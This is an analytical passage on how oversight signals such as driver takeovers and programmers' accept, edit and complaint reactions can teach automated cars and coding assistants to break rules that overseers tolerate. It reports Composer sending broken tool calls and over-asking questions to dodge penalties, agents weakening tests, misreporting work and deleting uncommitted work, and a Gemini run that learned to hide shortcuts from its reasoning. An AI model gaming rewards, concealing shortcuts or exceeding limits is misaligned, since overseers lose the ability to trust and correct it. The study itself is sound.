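In Europe, Tesla has asked regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is faster. It supports the request with 708 driving samples from its European engineering fleet, all of which already show the car above that limit. In 12 of the 680 samples that remained after excluding low speeds, the car was slightly faster than the median of surrounding traffic, and it was never faster than the fastest vehicle.

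Tesla presents this as a way to correct wrongly detected limits, and a car that drives too slowly because of a misread sign can be dangerous. But the comparison only shows whether the car kept pace with others. If the system read a 50 km/h sign correctly and everyone else was doing 65, the car would still pass at 65. Tesla's engineers chose other drivers' behaviour as the standard, so the evidence again supports the view that the violation is designed, at least where the detected limit is right.

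### Miles between interventions

Two large screens in Tesla's Utah labelling office displayed the number of miles FSD drove between driver interventions, according to the Reuters article in Carrier Management. One former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. The metric has an obvious attraction, since a car that never needs help is close to driving itself. But its value depends on what drivers object to:

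miles between interventions = miles driven / Σ (events of each kind × φ for that kind).

The table applies the invented intervention probabilities from the earlier stop-sign example to a car that drives 1,000 miles and passes 200 stop signs. The other assumptions are that pressing the accelerator counts as an intervention and that the driver intervenes ten more times for reasons unrelated to stop signs.

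| Overseers | Miles between interventions if the car always stops | Miles between interventions if it always rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 5 |
| Tolerant | 100 | 100 |
| Violation-preferring | 14 | 71 |

With drivers who prefer violations, a car that switches from full stops to rolling ones appears five times as good. With tolerant drivers, the switch doesn't change the figure, so the developer still has a poor incentive. A team could double the figure by halving the other interventions, but spending a month eliminating rolling stops would leave it unchanged.

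Speeding can raise the number of miles between interventions even if the driver takes over just as often. A driver who takes over once an hour to stop for coffee travels 65 miles between interventions at 65 mph and 84 miles at 84 mph.

The figure therefore depends on the people supervising the car as well as the car itself. InsideEVs reported a test of 2024 software in which drivers from the testing company AMCI intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. Owners of the same model might have gone much further between interventions simply because they tolerated more of the car's behavior.

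The metric works better when overseers have clear instructions to be strict. Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, where a safety driver was supposed to disengage it to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. FSD passed 99.7% of 47,474 crosswalk tests but only 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests. Tesla classed none of the 191 stop-sign failures as safety-critical, so an owner might have let many of them pass.

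Tesla scores a test as a pass when the car handles it safely and the driver does not disengage, so an incomplete stop may count as a success if the safety driver misses or tolerates it. Tesla also says it trains its European engineering operators to use the system with as little human input as possible.

In the 2010s, California made disengagements a public statistic by requiring companies that tested autonomous cars on its roads to report them. Its definition covered failures of the technology and cases in which the test driver had to take over for safety, so the reports would omit an uneventful rolling stop that the driver tolerated. The rule did not apply to driver-assistance systems that owners supervise, such as FSD.

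### Regulators depend on objections too

NHTSA opened its main investigation into FSD's traffic violations, PE25012, in October 2025. The investigation covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article that Sina Auto republished as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Tesla did not immediately respond but updated the software that week.

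By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency's letter to Tesla, lists red-light violations, driving in the wrong direction, misuse of turn lanes, and violations at railway crossings, but not speeding. The investigation was still active in May 2026, when Reuters counted it among four open NHTSA investigations into FSD and Autopilot.

These cases are weak evidence that tolerant drivers taught the cars to break the law. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews show that drivers object to running red lights. Some owners also complained to NHTSA that FSD had failed to identify the signal correctly, which would be an error rather than a learned preference for ignoring the light. Training may still have strengthened some of this behaviour when drivers failed to react in time.

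The investigation also relies on reports that can miss violations drivers tolerate. Complaints come from people who noticed a violation, minded it and took the trouble to report it, and crash reports require a crash. A regulator working from these reports will learn much more about cars running red lights than about speeding that drivers enjoy. The 2022 recall shows that an agency can act without complaints, but in that case Tesla had built the violation as a function and could describe it exactly.

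A newer case concerns cars that customers do not supervise. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened DP26010 to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The case covers about 1,000 vehicles, and the agency records no crashes or injuries. NHTSA had not decided whether to open an investigation by 13 October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), and Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

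Some of these robotaxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over. If the allegation is true, three videos are not enough to establish why the cars were speeding. The software could have learned to speed in cars with supervising owners, but the cause could equally be the speed that engineers allow or a failure to detect a limit that applies only at certain times of day. Claims Journal also reported that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, which makes a detection error more plausible.

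### Cars with no customer at the wheel

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a useful comparison because its passengers do not supervise the car. By May 2026, it ran fully driverless cars in 11 US metropolitan areas. In 2025, the company said it had made its cars more assertive to cope with busy city traffic. That change can't have come from customers letting violations pass at the wheel, because no customers were at the wheel. It could have come from human driving data, engineers' decisions, Waymo's own test staff or passengers' complaints about slow rides.

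Waymo's cars have also faced allegations of serious violations. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into cars that had failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board began a similar investigation several months later. These cases show that an automated car can break a traffic rule without a tolerant customer behind the wheel, though not that assertive driving caused the failures. Violations by supervised Teslas are therefore not enough to show that their drivers taught the cars to break traffic law.

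The comparison has limits. Braga notes that Waymo and Cruise, another robotaxi developer, have described their testing as more controlled or their systems as "fundamentally different" from Tesla's. Waymo also relied on human test drivers while developing its cars, so its training may have drawn on when people intervened and when they didn't, even without customers at the wheel.

### What would isolate the cause

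Public evidence shows that cars broke traffic law and that people tolerated it. Test drivers waited while cars broke the law, managers gave speeding a low priority, and owners chose a profile that speeds. But this evidence does not show that learning from interventions caused any of the violations. Other explanations are sufficient to account for Tesla's documented violations, and outsiders don't know how Tesla uses takeovers to train FSD, or whether and how it uses the absence of a takeover.

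Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is responsible | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed setting | The violation starts and stops with a setting or a software switch | The settings and software version for each drive |
| Copied human driving | A model trained only on human driving already commits the violation | Tests of the model before it receives any intervention data |
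| Misreading | The car does not recognise the sign or light, or reads it wrongly | Logs of what the car detected |
| Drivers who never object | Adding data from tolerant drivers preserves or increases a violation that data from strict drivers removes | Versions of the model that differ only in this data |

Tesla could test directly whether driver feedback teaches its cars to break traffic law. It would train three copies of one model, the first with intervention data from tolerant drivers, the second with the same amount from strict drivers, and the third with none. All three would then drive through the same junctions while an independent check counted violations. If the tolerant copy rolled through 12% of stop signs and the copy without intervention data through 10%, about 3,800 stop signs per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a small number for a company with a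 large fleet and a simulator. If all three copies rolled through equally often, learning from interventions would be a poor explanation for the violations.

Some of the records NHTSA has requested would help explain individual incidents. For every crash in PE25012, the agency wants a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the car detected, what it planned to do, whether the system considered the driver attentive, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated. If a car recognised a red light and still planned to drive through it, misreading the light is an unlikely cause. If the driver was watching and did nothing, tolerance becomes more plausible than distraction, although the driver may just have reacted too slowly.

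But these timelines cover crashes, and tolerated violations usually don't end in one. They would also show what the car planned but not how the network came to plan it. The letter does ask Tesla for its own tests and the reason behind every relevant software change, which might fill part of that gap. Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026, and the company can request confidential treatment for what it submits. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in federal crash records also limit what the public can learn.

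The launch of Mad Max allows a weaker test that needs no new training run. Researchers with access to fleet data could compare how fast cars set to Standard drove on the same roads before and after Tesla trained on drives that included Mad Max. If those cars began to speed more while their settings and detected speed limits stayed the same, they may have learned to do so from the Mad Max drives. However, Tesla changes many things in each update, and former labellers told Reuters that some behaviours improved while others got worse. An increase in speeding would therefore justify running the controlled experiment but could not replace it.

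## What do coding assistants learn from accepted, edited and rejected work?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described how it trains two of its models on users' reactions, whereas outsiders can't tell how Tesla trains on takeovers. Public data on how programmers supervise their assistants is also better than public data on how drivers supervise cars. Thousands of recorded sessions show what a person asked for, what the assistant did and which lines the person kept.

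### What each reaction can miss

A programmer often has to press a key to accept a suggested line, or click to let an agent run a command. (An agent here is an assistant that edits files and runs commands over many steps.) These actions are better evidence of approval than a driver's inaction, but they cover only what the programmer noticed.

| Reaction | What it shows at best | A violation it can miss |
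|---|---|---|
| Accepting a completion | The code looked useful at a glance | A database query that lets an attacker insert commands |
| Keeping an edit | The person has found no reason to change it yet | A test that the assistant weakened until it passed |
| Rewriting an edit | The person preferred something else | Any violation that the rewrite leaves in place or adds |
| Sending a dissatisfied follow-up | The person noticed something they disliked | A project rule that the person doesn't care about |
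| Interrupting an agent | The person wanted it to stop | An unrequested action that was over before the person could react |
| Approving a permission request | The person let the command run | A command that does more than the task requires |

As with takeovers, a person corrects a violation only if they notice it, object to it and act in time. Acting in time is often easier in code, because people can undo most edits hours later. Noticing is harder, because a program with a missing access check works normally when its author tries it out, while anyone watching the road can see a car roll through a stop sign.

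Follow-up messages also need interpreting. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback if the person corrects, refuses, interrupts or redirects the agent's work, or asks a question that doubts one of its choices. Accepting the work and moving on does not count. This is a sensible definition of dissatisfaction, but under it a tolerant user who sees the agent break a project rule and gives it the next task has not pushed back.

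### Tab learns which suggestions people accept

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach it both. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

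0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. For each suggestion, the method computes how a small change to the network's weights would alter the probability of making that suggestion, then multiplies the result by the reward. Averaged over many users, these adjustments make rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The calculation is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting users' reactions to them. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

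The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users got about as much help as before with fewer distractions.

Tab's training counts a suggestion that the user ignores as rejected. An insecure suggestion therefore gets no credit by default, but it can earn credit if users find it attractive enough to accept. Suppose the model can suggest a short database query that pastes in a visitor's text unchecked, or a longer one that handles the text safely. If users accept the short version 60% of the time and the safe one 50%, the expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.25, so training favours the insecure version. The safe version would come out ahead only if more than one in six of the users who would have accepted the insecure one spotted the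 flaw and rejected it.

These acceptance rates are invented, and the model's earlier training may have taught it to write safe queries anyway. But the reward described here has no term for security, so training on it doesn't support that habit and may weaken it.

### Composer learns from what users do next

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks that involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these simulations reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Cursor therefore gives new versions of Composer to real users and turns their responses into rewards.

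In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version. Software extracts rewards from them, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, speed matters because the training data should come from the version being trained, or one very close to it.

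In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, where different users were given different versions, edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates. If 10% of edits had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that down to about 9.7%. This is a modest gain, but several such gains could add up quickly with releases every few hours.

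The first two figures measure the kind of reaction that Composer is trained on, so they show that the training did what Cursor intended. They don't show whether the code became more secure or followed more of the project's rules. At the time of the post, Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw can take months to discover.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

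Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it must send a correctly formed request, known as a tool call. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so a broken call never received a negative reward. Composer learned to send one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose Composer attempts a hard task 90% of the time and sends a broken call the other 10%, and the broken calls are left out of the training data. Most attempts fail, so training makes attempting less likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls can become more likely even though no example rewarded them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

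In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually discouraged it from asking more. Without a change, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

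Both exploits avoided a penalty in training. The broken call produced no training example, and the question produced one that carried no penalty for bad code. A tolerated rolling stop goes unpenalised in the same two ways.

Cursor had a good chance of catching these two, because users notice when nothing gets done. But if Composer weakened tests and users kept the result, Cursor's published measures would improve, because more edits would persist and fewer users would complain.

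### When users want the shortcut

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live users gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. They write that if the reward truly reflects what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

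The condition in that sentence often fails. Cursor bases its reward on users' reactions, and a user who doesn't know about a flaw keeps the code. This doesn't refute the claim, since the reward in such cases doesn't capture what the user wants. But it makes the claim less useful, because Cursor can't tell from the reaction alone whether the condition holds.

A user who knowingly wants a shortcut is a bigger problem. Suppose a company forbids changing a test just to make it pass, but a programmer an hour from a deadline wants the tests to pass. The assistant loosens the test, and the programmer reads the change, understands it and keeps it. The reward matches what this user wanted, but training on it makes the model worse for colleagues who rely on the test, and for customers if the test was there to protect their data. Cursor's conclusion follows only if "better" means better for the user.

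Training can favour a shortcut even when some users object to it. Suppose a proper fix to the code works 60% of the time, a success earns +1 and a dissatisfied follow-up earns −1, so the expected reward is 0.2. If a share d of users objects to a weakened test and the rest are satisfied, weakening the test has an expected reward of 1 − 2d. Training then favours the proper fix only if more than 40% of users object. If 30% object, the shortcut earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as the proper fix. The shortcut has an advantage even when users only tolerate it, because it makes the task look finished, whereas rolling and stopping tied for the tolerant driver in the stop-sign example.

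Cursor can reasonably reply that most programmers want code that works and that they won't regret. A bad shortcut can also annoy the same user a day later. How far this protects the rules probably depends on who has to deal with the consequences. A programmer who has to maintain the code has a reason to object to a weakened test, but one who is about to hand the code to someone else has much less reason to.

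Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to specific organisations. If staff at one company reject weakened tests and staff at another keep them, the two companies could end up with different assistants even if their written policies are identical.

### How often people approve, and how that changes

A user's approval of a single command is only weak evidence that the command is safe. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the safe ones and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the latter being the rate among Anthropic's testers. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%. A refusal raises it to about 4%, but refusals are rare.

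According to Anthropic, users of its agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. A plan is more useful to judge than a single command, because it shows what the agent intends to do while changing course is still easy. Some rejections may just ask for a small change, but developers would probably still learn more about what people object to from their responses to plans than from their responses to command prompts.

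Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. If a developer counted every command that ran under such a rule as approved, a single decision by a user could supply thousands of positive examples.

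It is also hard to tell how far an approval extends. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic built an automated checker for such cases, and in most of the misses the company examined, the checker detected the danger but treated an earlier approval or a vague request as permission for the action. Software that turns approvals into rewards could easily make the same mistake.

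People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

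Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each action in advance. That is plausible, and it suggests that auto-approval doesn't always mean neglect. But experienced users may also assign longer tasks, and a longer turn gives them more chances to interrupt. For training, the change means that the most experienced overseers provide fewer judgements of individual actions, and their objections depend more on noticing a problem as it happens.

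Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. A method like RLIF, which penalises the action before each intervention, would therefore penalise harmless work in at least about 19% of these cases.

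### What users correct in real sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 recorded sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back, and found 16,118. An episode could have more than one problem.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint set by the developer | 38% |
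| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

Rule-breaking is the most common complaint, but this is less encouraging for learning from feedback than it seems, because the rules are the developers' own instructions, such as marking tasks as done only after approval or keeping a database change minimal. People's strictness about instructions they have just typed is weak evidence of how they treat a company's security policy, which somebody else wrote.

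The study also excludes tolerated violations by design. Its first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, including some where the language model had classed the agent's behaviour as a problem although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. A second pass removed candidates that the evidence didn't support. This was the right choice for a study of developers' complaints, but it means the results can't show how often agents broke rules that developers didn't mind them breaking.

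Tang and colleagues note that the data also omits silent repairs. A developer who fixes a small bug in the editor leaves no message, so the data covers broken instructions and overreach more completely than minor coding errors. An assistant trained only on messages would learn too little about those errors.

Over the 15 months to April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. The shares involving broken constraints and misreported work grew, while the shares involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code, which tests can measure, more than following instructions and honest reporting, which are harder to measure. This would fit the pattern, but agents did not necessarily break more constraints than before, since the share can also grow when coding errors decline faster.

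Most episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust. In 11 episodes, the damage was hard to reverse, and most of these involved agents crossing an explicit limit, such as finalising a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. Developers can use a correction to train the next version of the model, but that doesn't restore the lost work.

### Insecure code that users keep

The best evidence on security comes from sessions linked to finished code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The study ran the security scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each commit (a set of changes saved to the project's history) and counted any warning that appeared only afterwards as a newly introduced vulnerability.

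| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that survived into commits | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines | Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human | Not applicable | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Almost only the agent ("vibe coding") | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

In vibe coding, the code that users chose to keep and commit had about one new vulnerability warning for every 2,100 lines, nearly four times the rate for code that people wrote themselves. Some of the warnings were for database queries and system commands that an attacker could tamper with.

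Vibe-coded sessions had the most vulnerabilities and also the highest share of surviving code, so a developer who rewarded survival alone would score that work highest. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher share may reflect either code closer to what users wanted or less scrutiny by users. If users scrutinized the code less, survival is least reliable as a signal of quality where agents write the most code.

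Users in Claude Code sessions, including vibe coders, pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, regardless of who wrote the code, and they interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate of insecure code was therefore high despite frequent objections. This is probably because people complain about problems they can see, such as a button that doesn't work, though the data doesn't link each vulnerability to what the user noticed. Baumann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it.

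The comparison can't isolate the effect of the agent because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. Semgrep also flags some patterns that are harmless in context. The middle row is fairly encouraging. When humans and agents wrote code together, they introduced slightly more vulnerabilities than humans alone but fixed twice as many. The net increase was about 0.07 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 for humans alone and 0.39 for vibe coding.

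### Learning from a user's edits

When a user rewrites the assistant's code, the two versions can be compared, so the preference methods used for driving would work here too. But such corrections seem to be rare. Baumann and colleagues' breakdown implies that users directly overwrote less than 3% of the code that agents produced, while they deleted or left out about 30%. Most discarded code therefore comes with no replacement, and the developer learns that it was unwanted but not whether it was wrong, insecure or part of an idea the user had abandoned.

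A rewrite can also mix several changes. Suppose a user fixes a bug, renames two variables and deletes an access check that slowed the program down. Training on a single comparison of the two versions reinforces all of these changes together. If many users fix the bug and only a few delete the check, enough examples could teach the assistant to fix the bug and keep the check, but if most users find the check annoying and delete it, the assistant learns to leave it out.

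Some user edits are mistakes. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests how coding agents respond when a user changes the code mid-task. In one condition, the agent could succeed only by opposing the user's edit, repairing the code and confirming that the repair worked. The edits turned solved tasks into unsolved ones about three times as often as the reverse. Some agents revised or removed the edit but still failed to produce a working solution.

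*SWE-Touch* measures behaviour within a session, not the effects of training on edits. It still shows the risk of treating the user's version as correct, since an assistant that learned to defer to every edit would fail in this condition. Developers could use the task reward to choose which edits to keep, as with the robot corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied. For code, tests could supply that reward, as long as the user hasn't weakened them.

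### A penalty on what the model wrote about its shortcuts

If users can penalise only the shortcuts they see, an assistant might learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. A training accident at Google shows how this can happen, although it involved no users. A penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

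During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the penalty, rather than ordinary drift during training, probably caused the change.

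The result applies to user feedback only by analogy. Google's penalty came from an automated training process that could read the reasoning, while users react to finished code and to the agent's summary of its work. Users also object to the shortcut itself when they find it, so their feedback discourages it somewhat. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

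Dissatisfied follow-ups could nonetheless create a similar pressure. Suppose an agent skips a required test. If its summary mentions this, half of the users complain. If the summary leaves it out, only one user in ten finds out and complains. With a fixed penalty for each complaint, the agent's expected penalty is a fifth as large when the summary leaves out the skipped test. Misreported work made up a growing share of the complaints that Tang and colleagues studied, but their data can't show whether training on user reactions contributed to this. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on user reactions and another without them, then comparing each copy's summaries with the changes it actually made.

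## Can the bias be removed by statistical methods?

Drivers' takeovers and programmers' complaints come from people who noticed something and minded it, so they are a poor sample of everything a system did. Courts, banks and hospitals have similar gaps in their records, and statisticians have developed methods for dealing with them. Some of these methods could help a developer estimate how many violations overseers let pass.

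### Missing labels and wrong labels

A judge who decides on bail has to predict whether the defendant will turn up in court if released. The court only learns the answer for defendants the judge releases. A program trained on these records learns about people whom judges already considered fairly safe, and it may be badly wrong about the rest. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the answer the program has to learn to predict.

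*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the problem with two variables. Y is the true label, and D is 1 if somebody's decision reveals Y and 0 if not. The record contains Y only where D = 1. An error rate computed from those rows applies only to them, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

A bank can't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a takeover log usually shows how fast the car crossed the stop line, whether or not anyone reacted. The log lacks a judgement of that behaviour. If the driver was reading a message, nobody judged it and the label is missing. If the driver watched the car roll through and was content, they judged it, but by their own standard. A developer who wants to know whether the behaviour was legal, and treats the lack of a takeover as a sign that it was, has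 a wrong label. Most of the methods below are designed for missing labels and assume that the recorded ones are right.

Software can count rolling stops directly when the speed log and a map are enough to identify them. Statistical estimation is more useful for violations that the car's software fails to recognise, such as a turn on red where its cameras missed the sign forbidding it. Somebody also has to decide which facts amount to a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* questions the assumption that a program trained on factual labels can support judgements about whether a person broke a rule.

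### Ten thousand stop signs

Suppose a fleet approaches stop signs 10,000 times and rolls through on 2,000 of those approaches, or 20%. The developer doesn't know this rate. Strict drivers are at the wheel for a random 10% of the approaches, and they take over at 90% of the rolling stops they see. The other drivers never take over, and nobody takes over when the car stops fully.

The strict drivers supervise 1,000 approaches, including 200 rolling stops, and take over 180 times. Dividing takeovers by approaches across all drivers gives 1.8%, less than a tenth of the true rate of rolling stops. If the absence of a takeover counts as approval, 1,820 illegal crossings are labeled acceptable in the training data.

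The strict group alone gives 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. They miss a tenth of rolling stops, so dividing by 0.9 gives the correct 20%. Chance would typically put this estimate off by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the error this method removes.

The weakest part of this correction is the assumed catch rate of 0.9. The same 180 takeovers could come from drivers who caught 60% of 300 rolling stops, and the true rate would then be 30%. An audit could determine the catch rate by measuring how many violations the strict drivers miss, which their takeovers alone can't reveal.

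### Modelling the decision to take over

The robot-learning method *MILE* uses human takeovers to estimate when and why people step in. It is the only method in this section designed for takeovers and tested on them. The others come from fields such as bail, lending, medicine, patents and child protection, and seem to be untested on takeovers.

The model gives the chance that a person takes over in situation s, if they would themselves choose action a:

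P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c).

Q(s,a) is how good the person considers their own action, E[Q(s,a′)] is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 2.3% for −2. The overall chance of a takeover is the average of this probability over the actions the person might choose.

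Nobody can observe Q directly, so *MILE* assumes that people choose better actions more often, with the difference in value between two actions equal to the difference in their log probabilities. One network learns how the person would act, and its log probabilities also provide the values. A second network learns what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks until they reproduce when people took over and what those people did next.

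In the model with c = 2, a driver who stops fully 95% of the time and expects the car to roll has a 79% chance of taking over. For a driver who rolls as often as they stop, the chance is 2.3%. Not taking over therefore doesn't have to mean full approval, because the driver may have disliked the car's behaviour too little to intervene.

But if taking over is a nuisance and c is 5, the first driver's chance falls to 1.9%. A strict driver who finds takeovers tiresome then leaves nearly the same record as an easy-going one who doesn't. Their rare corrections would differ, but collecting enough of them would take a long time. *MILE* sets c by hand for each task instead of estimating it from the data.

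The test results are encouraging but limited. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, a real robot arm put an octagonal block through a matching hole 80% of the time. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. The simulated tests are weaker evidence about people, because the simulated overseers followed the same formula that the method then fitted.

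The formula also uses only the current situation, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to stalled progress over several steps. And it assumes that people predict the robot accurately. Better models could relax both assumptions, but Q would still be the overseer's own valuation. If a driver rolls through half of all stop signs, a perfect fit would produce a car that also rolls through half of them.

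### Weighting the cases on record

Inverse-probability weighting corrects a lopsided sample by counting rare cases more often. If a case had a one-in-ten chance of getting into the record, it counts ten times. In general, the weight is

w = 1 / P(D = 1 | x),

where x stands for the recorded features of the case. In the stop-sign example, a rolling stop has a 10% chance of meeting a strict driver and then a 90% chance of a takeover, or 9% altogether. Each takeover counts 11.1 times, and 180 of them stand for 2,000 rolling stops.

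The method becomes more useful when drivers choose their own roads. Suppose half of the 2,000 approaches are at busy junctions, where the car rolls 10% of the time, and half are at quiet ones, where it rolls 30% of the time. The strict drivers live in town and make 900 of their 1,000 approaches at busy junctions. They now take over only 108 times, so the earlier calculation gives 12%.

If the log records the type of junction, weighting repairs this. Strict drivers cover 18% of the busy approaches and 2% of the quiet ones, so the corrected total is

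(81/0.18 + 27/0.02) / 0.9 = 2,000.

The correction raises the estimate's typical chance error from about 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, because the 27 takeovers at quiet junctions now account for three quarters of the estimate.

Weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the strict drivers also favour quiet junctions with a clear view of the sign, where the car rolls only 10% of the time, they would take over nine times instead of 27. The weighted estimate would then be half the true rate, with no sign of the error in the log.

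| Strict drivers | Takeovers | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all roads at random | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| Mostly at busy junctions | 108 | 12% | 20% |
| Mostly at busy junctions, and at the easier quiet ones | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| None in the fleet | 0 | None | None |

The true rate is 20% in every row, and every estimate includes the division by 0.9. In the last row, the chance of a takeover is zero, so there are no takeovers to weight. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if no strict driver uses quiet junctions.

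De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are normal in records of expert decisions, because experts often all make the same decision in easy cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the court records contain little about how they would behave if released.

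Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that weighting can support an exact answer if labels are missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of seeing a label does not depend on the label itself. Takeovers violate this condition because people step in when they see something wrong. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) includes simulated patient data with the same problem, where the label affects which patients are recorded. The weights in that simulation are still exact because the researchers chose the selection probabilities themselves, whereas a developer would have to find out what the probabilities are.

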